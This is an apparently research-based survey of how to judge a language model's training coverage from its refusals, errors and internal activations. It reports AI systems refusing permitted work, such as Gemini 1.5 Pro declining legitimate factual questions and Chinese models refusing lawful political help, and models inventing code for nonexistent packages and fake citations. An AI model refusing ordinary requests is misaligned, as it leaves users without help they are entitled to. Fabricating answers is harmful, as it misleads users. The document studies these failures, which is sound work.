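Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4.5-Air refused and answered correctly at almost the same rates, but Qwen's refusals were concentrated on questions it would have got wrong, while GLM's were much closer to random. Size and accuracy predicted the index poorly. The developer mattered more. Both Claude models scored highest, and all the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models scored lower than their accuracy would suggest.

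Pan and colleagues then gave five of the models four prompts that encouraged more or less caution. The refusal rate varied about four times as much as the index, each relative to its own average. The prompts seem to shift a model's threshold for abstaining but have little effect on which questions it is uncertain about. Differences in refusal rates between models therefore mostly reflect different thresholds.

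The index measures errors rather than training coverage. If a fact appeared once in the training text but the model failed to store it and refuses the question, the refusal still raises the index. The estimate also needs a large set of questions, and Pan and colleagues warn that it may not apply to safety refusals. The two passes do suggest a check for a single abstention. If the model says it doesn't know, but its best guess is correct and would be very hard to get right by luck, the training text almost certainly covered the fact.

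### When refusals are rare

FinDendro's models disclaimed so many covered facts that a disclaimer was weak evidence that a fact was missing. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) found the reverse for programming requests. It tested 17 models with downloadable weights on 270 requests that no program can satisfy and 91 solvable ones. Some of the impossible requests ask for mathematically impossible algorithms, and others name software packages that do not exist. The study created the solvable requests by making small changes to the impossible ones, such as replacing an invented package with a real one.

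The models refused 31% of the impossible requests and produced made-up or unfounded code for 54%. In the other 15%, they found a legitimate way to help, such as correcting a misspelled package name. On the solvable requests, the models wrongly refused once in 1,547 replies.

At these rates, a refusal is nearly 500 times as likely when the request is impossible as when it is possible. One case is too few to estimate the rate of wrongful refusals precisely, but even if the true rate were one in 280, the ratio would be over 80. So when one of these models says that a package does not exist, it is very probably right. When it doesn't refuse, the likelihood ratio is about 0.7, which lowers a 50% prior probability that the request is impossible only to 41%. The refusal is therefore the informative reply for code, whereas for GPT-5 and dated facts it was the claim to know.

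The solvable requests may make the models look better than they are, since the real packages in them were presumably better known than most. A fairer comparison for training coverage would use real packages that hardly anyone has written about, and models might refuse those requests more often.

The study also shows that missing coverage predicts refusal poorly. An invented package has no documentation for a model to learn from, yet the models made up code for 94% of the requests that named a nonexistent JavaScript package, compared with 14% of those that misspelled a real package's name. Of the 17 models, 16 treated one invented name, "dotenv-vault-lite", as real, and DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, configuration options and a security tip for it. Dasu and colleagues conclude that whether a model refuses depends on whether the request looks suspicious or ordinary.

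Larger models were much better at recognising impossible algorithms, with the share of unfounded code falling from 84% for the smallest group to 32% for the largest. For nonexistent packages and features, it fell only from 88% to 61%. Requests phrased as routine documentation work produced unfounded code 64% of the time, compared with 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language. The choice of request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of model explained 15%.

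Some replies fell between answering and refusing. In 19% of the cases with unfounded code, the model first warned that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. Dasu and colleagues did not count these as refusals, but the warnings are still useful evidence about training coverage. Two MiniMax models sometimes used their whole output allowance on reasoning and returned nothing. When the researchers reran nine such cases from one of the models, six ended in refusals. An empty reply may therefore hide a refusal, but it may also mean only that the model reached its output limit.

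### Refusals that come from rules

Researchers have studied policy refusals most closely in Chinese models, because China's rules for generative AI require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Censorship also removes some subjects from the Chinese web, and so from training text. A refusal to discuss a dissident might therefore come from these rules or from missing training text.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu tried to distinguish a model's refusal to answer from a lack of knowledge. They asked four models from China and five from elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually in 100 separate conversations per model. The questions cover events that Chinese censors removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked.

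When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Pan and Xu then made three comparisons to see whether missing training text could explain the gap.

They first asked the questions in English as well. If gaps in Chinese-language text caused the refusals, a model should refuse more often in Chinese than in English. All the models did, but the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between the Chinese models and the others. This is good evidence that missing text isn't the whole explanation. It could still be part of it, because a developer can filter English pages too.

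Pan and Xu also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions. The Chinese models refused these far less often, which suggests that they are not simply more cautious or less capable in general. This is weaker evidence against missing text than it appears, because Pan and Xu chose the 30 topics partly by checking that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, had information about them. Chinese training text is also most likely to cover those topics, so missing text would also predict fewer refusals.

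In the last comparison, by release date, ChatGLM refused least. It was the only Chinese model released before the rules took effect in August 2023. But ChatGLM was also developed at a university, which may explain why it refused less often, and one model cannot establish a trend. Pan and Xu state that their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

Wrong answers raise the same problem. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu treat completely inaccurate answers as a sign of censorship, but they acknowledge that a model trained on little text about a person may also make things up. In another case, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, although its training data surely covered the Great Wall. The researchers suspect that nearby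 inscriptions praising Mao Zedong triggered the refusal.

### Changing one detail at a time

Comparing whole groups of models leaves too many differences uncontrolled. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, when they compared four Chinese and four American models on political and other harmful requests. The gap between the two groups was 18 percentage points larger for political requests, but it disappeared when they left out two American models.

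The better experiment used 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition or writing a statement of opinion. Each request had three versions, one set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in invented cities. The versions differed only in the city names and the word for the government.

| Models | Refused, China | Refused, foreign country | Refused, invented cities |
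|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models helped with most requests set in the invented cities and refused most of those set in China. Their training data surely contained far less about politics in the invented cities than in Beijing, so a lack of text cannot explain this pattern. Liu and colleagues do not claim to know whether the restriction came from pretraining, post-training or a filter around the model.

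In a separate test, the Chinese models had to say whether each request involved organising other people. Three of the four never refused this task, and they correctly recognised 95% of the political criticism that involved no organising. The same group of models had refused to help with 42% of such requests when the criticism targeted the government. The models could evidently tell the two kinds of request apart, so they did not refuse because they failed to understand the request.

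Moderation and training text can also combine to affect a model's answers. Fortune (2026) describes a paper in *Nature* that examined Chinese media in CulturaX, an open training dataset, and identified more than three million Chinese-language documents. Fortune presents this as a way propaganda enters models built outside China, but stresses that the evidence does not show deliberate manipulation. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* used a program that was 91% accurate at telling sanitised Chinese text from other text, and found signs of censorship bias in every model it tested. Politically slanted text may change what a model says without making it refuse, so a count of refusals would miss that effect.

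### Mistaken refusals and miscounted ones

Safety training also leads models to refuse ordinary factual questions. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,000 prompts from real conversations, chosen because models tended to answer them with false or unverifiable statements. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused nearly 10% of the hardest prompts, far more than the other models. The researchers read its refusals and judged that a quarter had no valid reason. For example, the model treated a request for studies on the recommended interval between COVID vaccines as a request for medical advice.

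About half of these unnecessary refusals came from an exaggerated concern about spreading misinformation, and 29% involved ethical or legal questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model, but the problem is relevant to any test of coverage. A user might expect a model to have seen little training text on obscure medical and legal topics, and can easily mistake a refusal for confirmation.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that keywords and simple rules were unreliable for detecting refusals, so they had GPT-4 Turbo identify them and sort them by reason. One category was lack of knowledge, but others, such as safety concerns, the risk of misinformation and requests for clarification, have little to do with training coverage.

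Pan and Xu identified refusals using keywords and a limit of 100 characters. Their list includes the Chinese for "sorry", "I cannot" and "I do not know". The method agreed more than 90% of the time with other judgements of whether the model had responded, which is accurate enough for their purpose. But by design it counts abstentions and policy refusals together, so the total can't be used to measure either one alone. It can also miss long, polite refusals because of the length limit. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which measured refusals to discuss political figures, also marked as refusals some replies that only said the model did not know the person.

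Models can also withhold help without refusing. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, 23% of the political replies avoided the request, for example by directing the user to official channels. In English, 2% did. Counting only outright refusals would have made the Chinese models seem more helpful in Chinese than they were.

### Telling the kinds of refusal apart

The wording of a refusal can indicate its cause. "I don't know who won" suggests an abstention, while "I can't discuss this" suggests a rule. An error message from a content filter, which Liu and colleagues sometimes received from a Qwen service, comes from outside the model and is no evidence about its training. Wording can also mislead, because a model may cite a lack of information when a rule is the real cause. For example, Pan and Xu received a reply from a Chinese model that no official information identified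 Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist, although he is one. Researchers who can inspect a model's internal activity have other ways to tell these cases apart.

A more reliable check is to ask a similar question that is about equally obscure but less sensitive. Suppose a model refuses to name the leader of a banned political group in a small town. If it names the head of the town's choir, missing text is a less likely reason for the refusal. If it answers "I don't know" to the choir question, the town may be absent from its training data.

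A second comparison is between well-known and obscure facts. Abstentions should become less likely as facts become better known, since better-known facts usually appear in more documents. Policy refusals should not become less likely, and may become more so. If a model gives the score of the men's basketball final in Finland but not the women's, it probably had too little data on the women's league. A refusal to discuss the most famous event in a country's recent history probably comes from a rule.

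Asking models from several developers shows whether a fact is generally available. If three other models independently give the correct score, it was probably in widely used training text, and the refusing model may well have seen it too. This evidence is indirect because developers filter their training data differently. If all the models abstain, missing or very thin coverage becomes more likely, though they may just tend to abstain on that kind of question, as four models did on exact share prices in FinDendro.

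Changing the language is the hardest check to interpret. A correct answer in English after a refusal in Chinese shows that the model has stored the fact, but not why it refused, since either moderation or weak recall in Chinese could be responsible. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* found very high refusal rates in Russian for two Russian systems, GigaChat and YandexGPT, which fits a domestic restriction. But Mistral, which is French, and Qwen and DeepSeek, which are Chinese, refused most often in Arabic, which domestic politics doesn't obviously explain.

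## Whether a wrong answer means the topic was missing

In the league study, Gemini 3 Flash gave an answer to every simple question from inside its training window, so a user could judge its coverage of the Finnish league only from its wrong answers. The scores may have been missing from its training text, but a model may also fail to produce a fact it has stored, as when GPT-5 picked the right figure for most of the facts it had denied knowing. Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how often this happens.

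### Separating storage from recall

The benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. Two questions test encoding by giving the model the article's text up to the fact. Four test recall without that text, and the other four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

A *direct question* asks for the entity that comes later in the Wikipedia text, such as the Boardwalk, the Manchester club where Oasis played its first gig. A *reverse question* asks for the one that comes first, in this case Oasis.

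Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and used Google Search to find those with more than one right answer. The researchers dropped a fact if any question about it failed a check. They tested 13 models without search tools, with and without *thinking*, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They tested encoding only without thinking, so that a model could not work out the fact from other facts. They used the results to place each fact in one of five profiles.

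| Profile | What the model does with the Oasis fact |
|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Cannot supply the fact from the Wikipedia text and fails the recall questions |
| Recall failure | Supplies the fact from the text but fails the recall questions, even with thinking |
| Direct recall | Supplies the fact from the text and answers the recall questions without thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Supplies the fact from the text but answers the recall questions only with thinking |
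| Inference without encoding | Cannot supply the fact from the text, but works out the answer, perhaps from knowing that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk hosted new bands there |

An ordinary accuracy score counts the first two profiles as wrong answers, but only an encoding failure gives reason to suspect missing coverage.

### Facts that models store but fail to recall

The strongest models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without thinking, and 11% to 12% with thinking. Recall failures made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors and a larger share of stronger models' errors.

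Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to encode 23%. A wrong answer is therefore better evidence that a small model hasn't stored the fact than that a large one hasn't.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because a model needs to pass only one of the two encoding questions but all four recall questions. If it passed each question for 90% of facts and its failures were independent, it would score 99% for encoding (1 − 0.1²) and 66% for recall (0.9⁴). Real failures on the same fact probably tend to occur together, which would make the effect smaller.

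Users usually ask one question, not four. GPT-5 failed at least one of the two direct questions for 17% of the facts it had encoded, so its average failure rate on a single direct question about these facts was between 8.5% and 17%. For reverse questions, the range is 13% to 26%.

### What this changes about rare facts

Kandpal and colleagues found that models do worse on facts that appear in few training documents, and later writers often took this to mean that models do not store rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages they used with facts from the least-viewed fifth. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

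| | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% |

The two groups differ by 5 percentage points in encoding and 21 in recall without thinking. These figures imply that Gemini had encoded about 86% of the facts from little-viewed pages that it failed to recall, so a wrong answer about a rare fact on this benchmark was usually a failure of recall.

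The comparison understates how much rarity affects storage, because encoding rates were close to 100% and could differ by only a few percentage points. Gemini failed to encode 5.5% of the rare facts and 0.5% of the popular ones, an 11-fold difference. Among the facts it did encode, the share it failed to recall was only 2.4 times as large for rare facts as for popular ones.

All the facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour when they choose training text. Even a fact from a little-viewed Wikipedia page may be far better covered than a score that appeared once on a Finnish sports site. The study therefore weakens the older explanation only for obscure Wikipedia subjects, and it doesn't measure how often models fail to store facts that Wikipedia leaves out. It also doesn't overturn the retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues, in which deleting the relevant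 documents caused errors.

Calderon and colleagues also infer from a model's behaviour whether it has encoded a fact. The source passages average 116 words, which might sometimes be enough context for a model to guess the fact, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. A model could also have encoded a fact and still fail both encoding questions.

### Reversing the question and turning on thinking

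Twelve of the 13 models in the WikiProfile tests recalled fewer facts when asked in reverse, a weakness researchers call the *reversal curse*. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% in reverse.

One explanation is that the model stores the connection in only one direction. If so, reverse questions should also be harder in multiple-choice form. They were easier for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had stored the connection but could not always produce the answer. The wrong options may have been easier to rule out in the reverse questions, although the researchers chose options of the same type and a similar theme.

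A user who gets a wrong answer can try asking the question in reverse. For example, the user could ask which club won the 2023 title and, in a separate conversation, when that club won its titles. This works better for names than for scores, because many basketball games end with the same score, such as 78–70.

Thinking helped more than might be expected, given that the questions need no chain of reasoning. Models trained to think before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but failed to recall without thinking, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Thinking raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 points on direct ones, nearly closing the gap between the two.

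With thinking, these models also became more consistent in giving right answers. Greater variety in their answers, with some right by chance, would not alone explain this. Gemma 3, by contrast, more often gave at least one right answer in eight tries when prompted to reason step by step, but was consistently right on fewer questions. Prompting an ordinary model to think is therefore a poor substitute for using one trained to do so.

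The simple question test should keep web search off but leave thinking on. Suppose that all the little-viewed Wikipedia pages were in Gemini 3 Pro's training text, and that it would fail the recall test on every fact missing from that text. Without thinking, it failed on about 40% of the facts from those pages, so a failure would multiply the odds that a fact was missing by 1/0.40, or 2.5. With thinking, it failed on about 21%, so the multiplier would be 4.7. If a fact had a 50% chance of being missing before the test, a failure would raise that chance to 71% without thinking and 83% with it. However, a model may infer the answer while thinking, so a right answer becomes slightly weaker evidence that the training text stated the fact.

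### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Changing the wording made no significant difference to the overall success rate in any of the 104 comparisons that Calderon and colleagues ran. But that rate stays the same if a new wording corrects some answers and makes as many others wrong.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, tested three open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They asked each question six times and kept those that a model answered correctly every time. They then changed the text around the question, for example by adding an instruction to be accurate or writing in the voice of a hesitant user. Of the kept questions, the models then got 4% to 6% wrong on TriviaQA and 7% to 14% wrong on Natural Questions.

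Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when instructed to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". The new prompts also contained one worked example instead of three, which may have caused some of the errors. Missing training text cannot explain these errors, because the model had just given the right answer six times. Two models seldom made such errors on the same questions, so asking a second model can help reveal them.

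Models can also be highly confident when they give wrong answers to questions they could have answered correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), 10% to 40% of these errors had confidence above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave to its answers and from how much repeated answers varied in meaning. A confident wrong answer therefore does not show that the model learned a false fact or lacked the correct one.

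### How many rewordings are enough

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) classifies wrong answers by testing whether the model answers correctly under a different wording, instruction or sampling setting. If it does, the wrong answer is called a *semantic illusion*. If no change tried produces the right answer and the model never expresses uncertainty, it is called a *confabulation*. About ten rewordings gave nearly the same classification as thirty.

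A semantic illusion is some evidence that the model stored the fact, but a lucky guess can also produce one. The models gave the right answer to the typical semantic illusion in only 13% to 17% of its rewordings. A model that guesses with a 5% chance of being right each time has a 40% chance of being right at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A right answer is stronger evidence if it recurs or would be very hard to guess.

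A confabulation does not by itself show that a topic was missing from training, because the model might still answer correctly if the question were reworded. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot tell whether a fact is absent from a model or stored but inaccessible. Of the 91 hallucination papers they reviewed, about 14 concluded that models needed outside knowledge, but about ten of those had not tested whether the errors disappeared with a different wording, instruction or sampling setting.

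### When a common fact crowds out a rare one

A model may also get a rare fact wrong because its training text contains much more about something similar. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote a paper with "Scaling Laws" in its title. It wrongly named Kaplan, who wrote a much better-known paper on scaling laws.

To study this effect without false statements in the training data, they trained models on artificial statements made from randomly chosen tokens. The statements came in pairs of groups that shared most of their wording but had different endings. One group had between 2 and 100 times as many statements as the other. The measure of overshadowing was

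R = h / r,

where r is how often the model correctly gives the common ending to prompts from the larger group, and h is how often it wrongly gives that ending to prompts from the smaller group. If P is the ratio between the sizes of the two groups, the results followed

R = α log(P/P₀),

where α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of P therefore raises R by the same amount, even if the number of statements in the smaller group stays fixed.

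This could make a hit count misleading. If a model's training text gained thousands of reports on Finnish men's basketball, the model might give men's results more often when asked about the women's league, even though its coverage of the women's league had not changed. A search for Finnish basketball would also return more pages, so hits and errors would rise together.

Overshadowing was also stronger in larger models, but the larger Gemma models in the WikiProfile tests stored and recalled more facts. Artificial statements that differ by only a few tokens may exaggerate the problem, because a fact in ordinary text usually comes with more detail.

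A change in how the model chooses its words can bring back some of the suppressed answers. Zhang and colleagues find the part of the question that the model is neglecting, such as "women's", and hide it to make a second version of the question. They then score each possible next token y by

log p(y | full question) − log p(y | question with that part hidden),

which favours tokens that depend on the neglected detail. On one artificial test, this raised Llama 2 7B's share of exactly correct answers from 21% to 47%. The method adds no facts, so the model already had the information it needed for the extra right answers.

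The wrong answer itself is a less reliable clue. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked models about film directors, singers and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured an answer's popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover it. Depending on the subject, about 40% to 70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers were more popular than the right ones. For birthplaces, the median wrong answer was covered by 186 editions and the median right answer by 75, and GPT-3.5 kept naming the same few cities. For films, the wrong directors were less popular, with a median of 5 editions compared with 21 for the right ones.

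A model with no information about a player would also guess a famous city, as the small model trained by Zucchet and colleagues did before it learned about individuals. A popular wrong answer could therefore result from missing coverage as well as from overshadowing.

### Inferring coverage from invented references

Some researchers compare error rates between whole subjects and attribute the differences to training coverage. The audit *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* collected 69,557 references from ten models and searched for them in three scholarly databases. It classed 26.6% of the references in language processing and AI as invented, compared with 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering.

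The audit attributes this order to how much of each field's literature the models had trained on. AI researchers post many papers and articles freely online, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. This explanation is plausible, but the audit did not measure how much text from each field was in any training set.

Its best support for the explanation comes from comparing recent and foundational papers within the same fields. The models invented 74.1% of their references when the prompt asked for recent papers and 55.0% when it asked for foundational ones, and all ten models did worse on recent papers. Older papers have had more time to gather citations, so their details probably appear in more training documents.

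The differences between fields could have other causes. The audit counted a reference as real only if it scored at least 80 out of 100 for similarity to a database entry. Of the references it counted as invented, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79, and 71 of a sample of 75 from that range were real. Counting the whole range as real would reduce the overall invention rate from 41.7% to 17.4%. The audit does not repeat the comparison between fields with this lower threshold, so their order might change.

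The databases may also favour some fields. The audit included Semantic Scholar partly for its coverage of computer science and biomedicine, which could help confirm real papers in those fields but not in structural engineering. The prompts asked for at least eight papers but told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed. On a narrow engineering topic, a model might name the few real papers it could and invent the rest to reach eight. Some references came from a task in which the models chose papers from a list in the prompt, and the rates for whole fields appear to include those references.

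The choice of model had a larger effect than the field. Between successive small models, the invention rate fell by 34 percentage points at OpenAI and rose by 8 at Anthropic. Coverage of the same four fields is unlikely to have improved so much at one company and worsened at the other. To test the audit's explanation properly, researchers would need models with open training data, where they could count the documents that mention each paper.

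### Error rates across languages

Languages allow a more direct comparison because researchers can estimate how much text each has online. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 11 open models questions in 30 languages, based on Wikipedia articles in each language. They trained a detector to mark false or unsupported tokens in the answers.

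Detectors make mistakes, so the researchers corrected the rate with

rate = (P × H) / (R × N),

where H is the number of tokens the detector marked and N is the total number of tokens. P is the share of marked tokens that are really hallucinated, and R is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector marks. If it marks 100 tokens out of 1,000, with P at 0.6 and R at 0.8, the estimated rate is 7.5%.

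The rates did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or its number of Wikipedia articles. Sindhi, with only about 18,000 articles, had the lowest rate, at 5.8% of tokens, and Hebrew had the highest, at 16.8%. Anyone who inferred coverage from these rates would conclude that the models had trained on more Sindhi than Hebrew.

Several features of the study could hide a real effect of coverage. The models gave shorter answers in languages they knew less well. The rate corrects for length, but the study did not measure how much of the relevant information an answer contained, so a vague answer could score well. The researchers had human-marked answers in only five languages, and estimated the detector's accuracy in the rest using errors inserted by GPT-4. A model can also learn a fact from English text and state it in Sindhi, so the amount of Sindhi online is a poor measure of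 how well the training text covered the facts in the questions.

Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) did find that hallucination rates varied between languages. In *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, they had models write biographies in 19 languages and found differences especially between languages with a lot of available text and those with little.

Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, tested five models in English, German, Danish and Icelandic. Depending on the model, 1% to 7% of the English answers and 18% to 60% of the Icelandic answers contained at least one hallucination. Missing facts cannot explain this gap, because each prompt included a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. The models may have handled Icelandic poorly because they had trained on little of it, or, as Thoresen and Smart warn, the program that marked the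 errors may have raised more false alarms in Icelandic.

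## What happens inside the model when it does not know

A wrong answer can look the same whether the model never learned the fact or learned it and failed to recall it. Researchers who have the model's weights can examine the calculations behind the reply. Those calculations give a strong signal of whether a name is familiar to the model, but a much weaker signal of whether its answer is right.

### Reading a model's internal activity

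A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, often a few thousand long, and passes it to the next layer. These numbers are the model's *activations*. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, but some combinations track a recognisable concept, such as basketball or doubt. Researchers call such a combination a *feature* and name it by reading the passages where it is most active.

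A *probe* is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. If h is the list of activations, a typical probe calculates

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where p is the estimated probability that, for example, the answer is correct. The researchers set the weights w and the constant b by training the probe on labelled examples. They usually score it by *AUROC*, the chance that it gives a higher value to a random example of one kind than to a random example of the other. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

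A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers turn a feature up or down while the model is running and see whether the reply changes.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, counted it as unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and excluded the rest. The labels therefore describe what the model could recall rather than what its training text contained.

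They gave each feature the score

s = f₁ − f₂,

where f₁ is the share of known names on which the feature is active and f₂ is the share of unknown ones. They then picked the feature whose lowest score across the four types of name was highest, and used the reverse difference to find one for unknown names. The unknown-name feature was active on the made-up player Wilson Brown, and also on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

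Turning up the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse almost every question about unknown names and even one about a well-known basketball player. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and the model invented an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that it had previously declined to answer. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

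Turning up the unknown-name feature also interfered with recall. The parts of the model that normally copy facts from the name to the end of the question, where the answer begins, took less information from the name. If the feature activates by mistake for a name the model knows, it could therefore cause a wrong answer as well as a refusal.

### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable approximation of the model with 30 million features, traced which features influenced one another, and checked the results by changing features in the real model.

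Haiku has "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks a question. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answered basketball. When asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the "can't answer" features stayed active and Haiku apologised that it had no record of him. When the researchers artificially increased the activity of the known-answer features, Haiku named a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

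The mechanism failed when the researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers turned the known-answer features down far enough, Haiku refused.

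This account is incomplete. Turning up the unknown-name features did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, and most of the changes had to be much larger than the features' normal activity to have an effect. Lindsey and colleagues also say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### A familiar name is not a known fact

This mechanism can go wrong in both directions. As a made-up example, suppose the "can't answer" signal starts at 10, a familiar name reduces it, and the model refuses if more than 5 remains.

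- **Famous name, obscure fact.** A user asks for a little-known paper by Karpathy. The name takes away 6, which leaves 4, so the model answers. If it has not stored the title, it invents one or borrows a famous one.
- **Obscure name, known fact.** A user asks which club a little-known Finnish basketball player belongs to. The name takes away 1, which leaves 9, so the model refuses, even if it has stored the club from a match report.

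Neither sum includes the fact itself. The Karpathy case is a real example of the first error. The evidence for the second, refusing when the model has the answer, is less direct. Gemma refused a question about a famous player when researchers turned up its unknown-name feature, so a signal of unfamiliarity can block an answer the model would otherwise give. Haiku also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, but Lindsey and colleagues did not test whether it had stored one.

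Familiarity with a name does not always determine whether a model answers. Intel is among the most familiar company names, yet GPT-5 responded that it did not know the company's share price for January 2021, and then picked the right figure. Models may also learn to refuse certain types of question.

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured familiarity and accuracy separately in four Polish models. The models had to say who each of 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes was. A language model graded five answers for each famous athlete, and an athlete counted as correct only if all five passed. The lenient grading standard ignored omissions and cut-off answers.

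| Parameters | Probe separating famous from invented names (AUROC) | Famous athletes correct, strict | Famous athletes correct, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.99 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.00 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.99 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 1.00 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model's activations separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, yet the model could say very little about the famous athletes without making a mistake. The signal also hardly ever led the models to refuse. They refused twice in 2,520 answers, two thirds of which were about obscure or invented athletes.

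The more useful comparison for training coverage is between obscure real names, which the training text may have mentioned, and invented names, which it can't have. The probes scored only 0.82 to 0.91 on this comparison, and Brzezinka warns that part of this may come from invented names looking odd. The signal is therefore a good indicator of whether a name is famous, but a weaker indicator of whether the model has ever read about it.

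### Wrong answers built on real associations

A model sometimes answers wrongly because it knows a good deal about the subject. It may state that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together in its training text. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, call this an *associated* hallucination. An *unassociated* hallucination hardly depends on the subject's name, as when a model guesses Portland as the birthplace of someone it knows nothing about.

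To tell them apart, they stopped information from the subject's name reaching the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed a wrong answer as associated if the change was larger than the average for right answers. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B per 100 questions, grouped by the subject's Wikipedia page views.

| Subjects | Right | Associated hallucination | Unassociated hallucination |
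|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest page views | 5 | 1 | 94 |
| Most page views | 52 | 14 | 34 |

About 1% of the wrong answers about the least-viewed subjects were associated, compared with 29% for the most-viewed. An associated error is therefore evidence that the training text covered the subject, though perhaps not the fact.

Probes separated unassociated hallucinations from right answers with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, but reached only 0.58 to 0.69 for associated hallucinations. Page views did no better than chance on associated hallucinations, with an AUROC of 0.48. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether the answer is true.

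This also limits what refusal training can achieve. After being trained to refuse on questions that had led to unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also refused about 30% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

### Missing knowledge or open-ended text

A model can also be uncertain because a sentence could reasonably continue in many ways. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one continuation, so uncertainty there reflects a lack of knowledge. "Vänern is" has many, and more training would not reduce them to one. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether activations distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty.

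They measured uncertainty about the next token by its *entropy*,

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible tokens. Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits and eight give 3. The researchers took tokens on which LLaMA 7B had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits and ran the same text through a larger LLaMA model. If the larger model was almost certain, they classed the smaller one's uncertainty as missing knowledge. If it was about as uncertain, they classed the uncertainty as inherent in the text.

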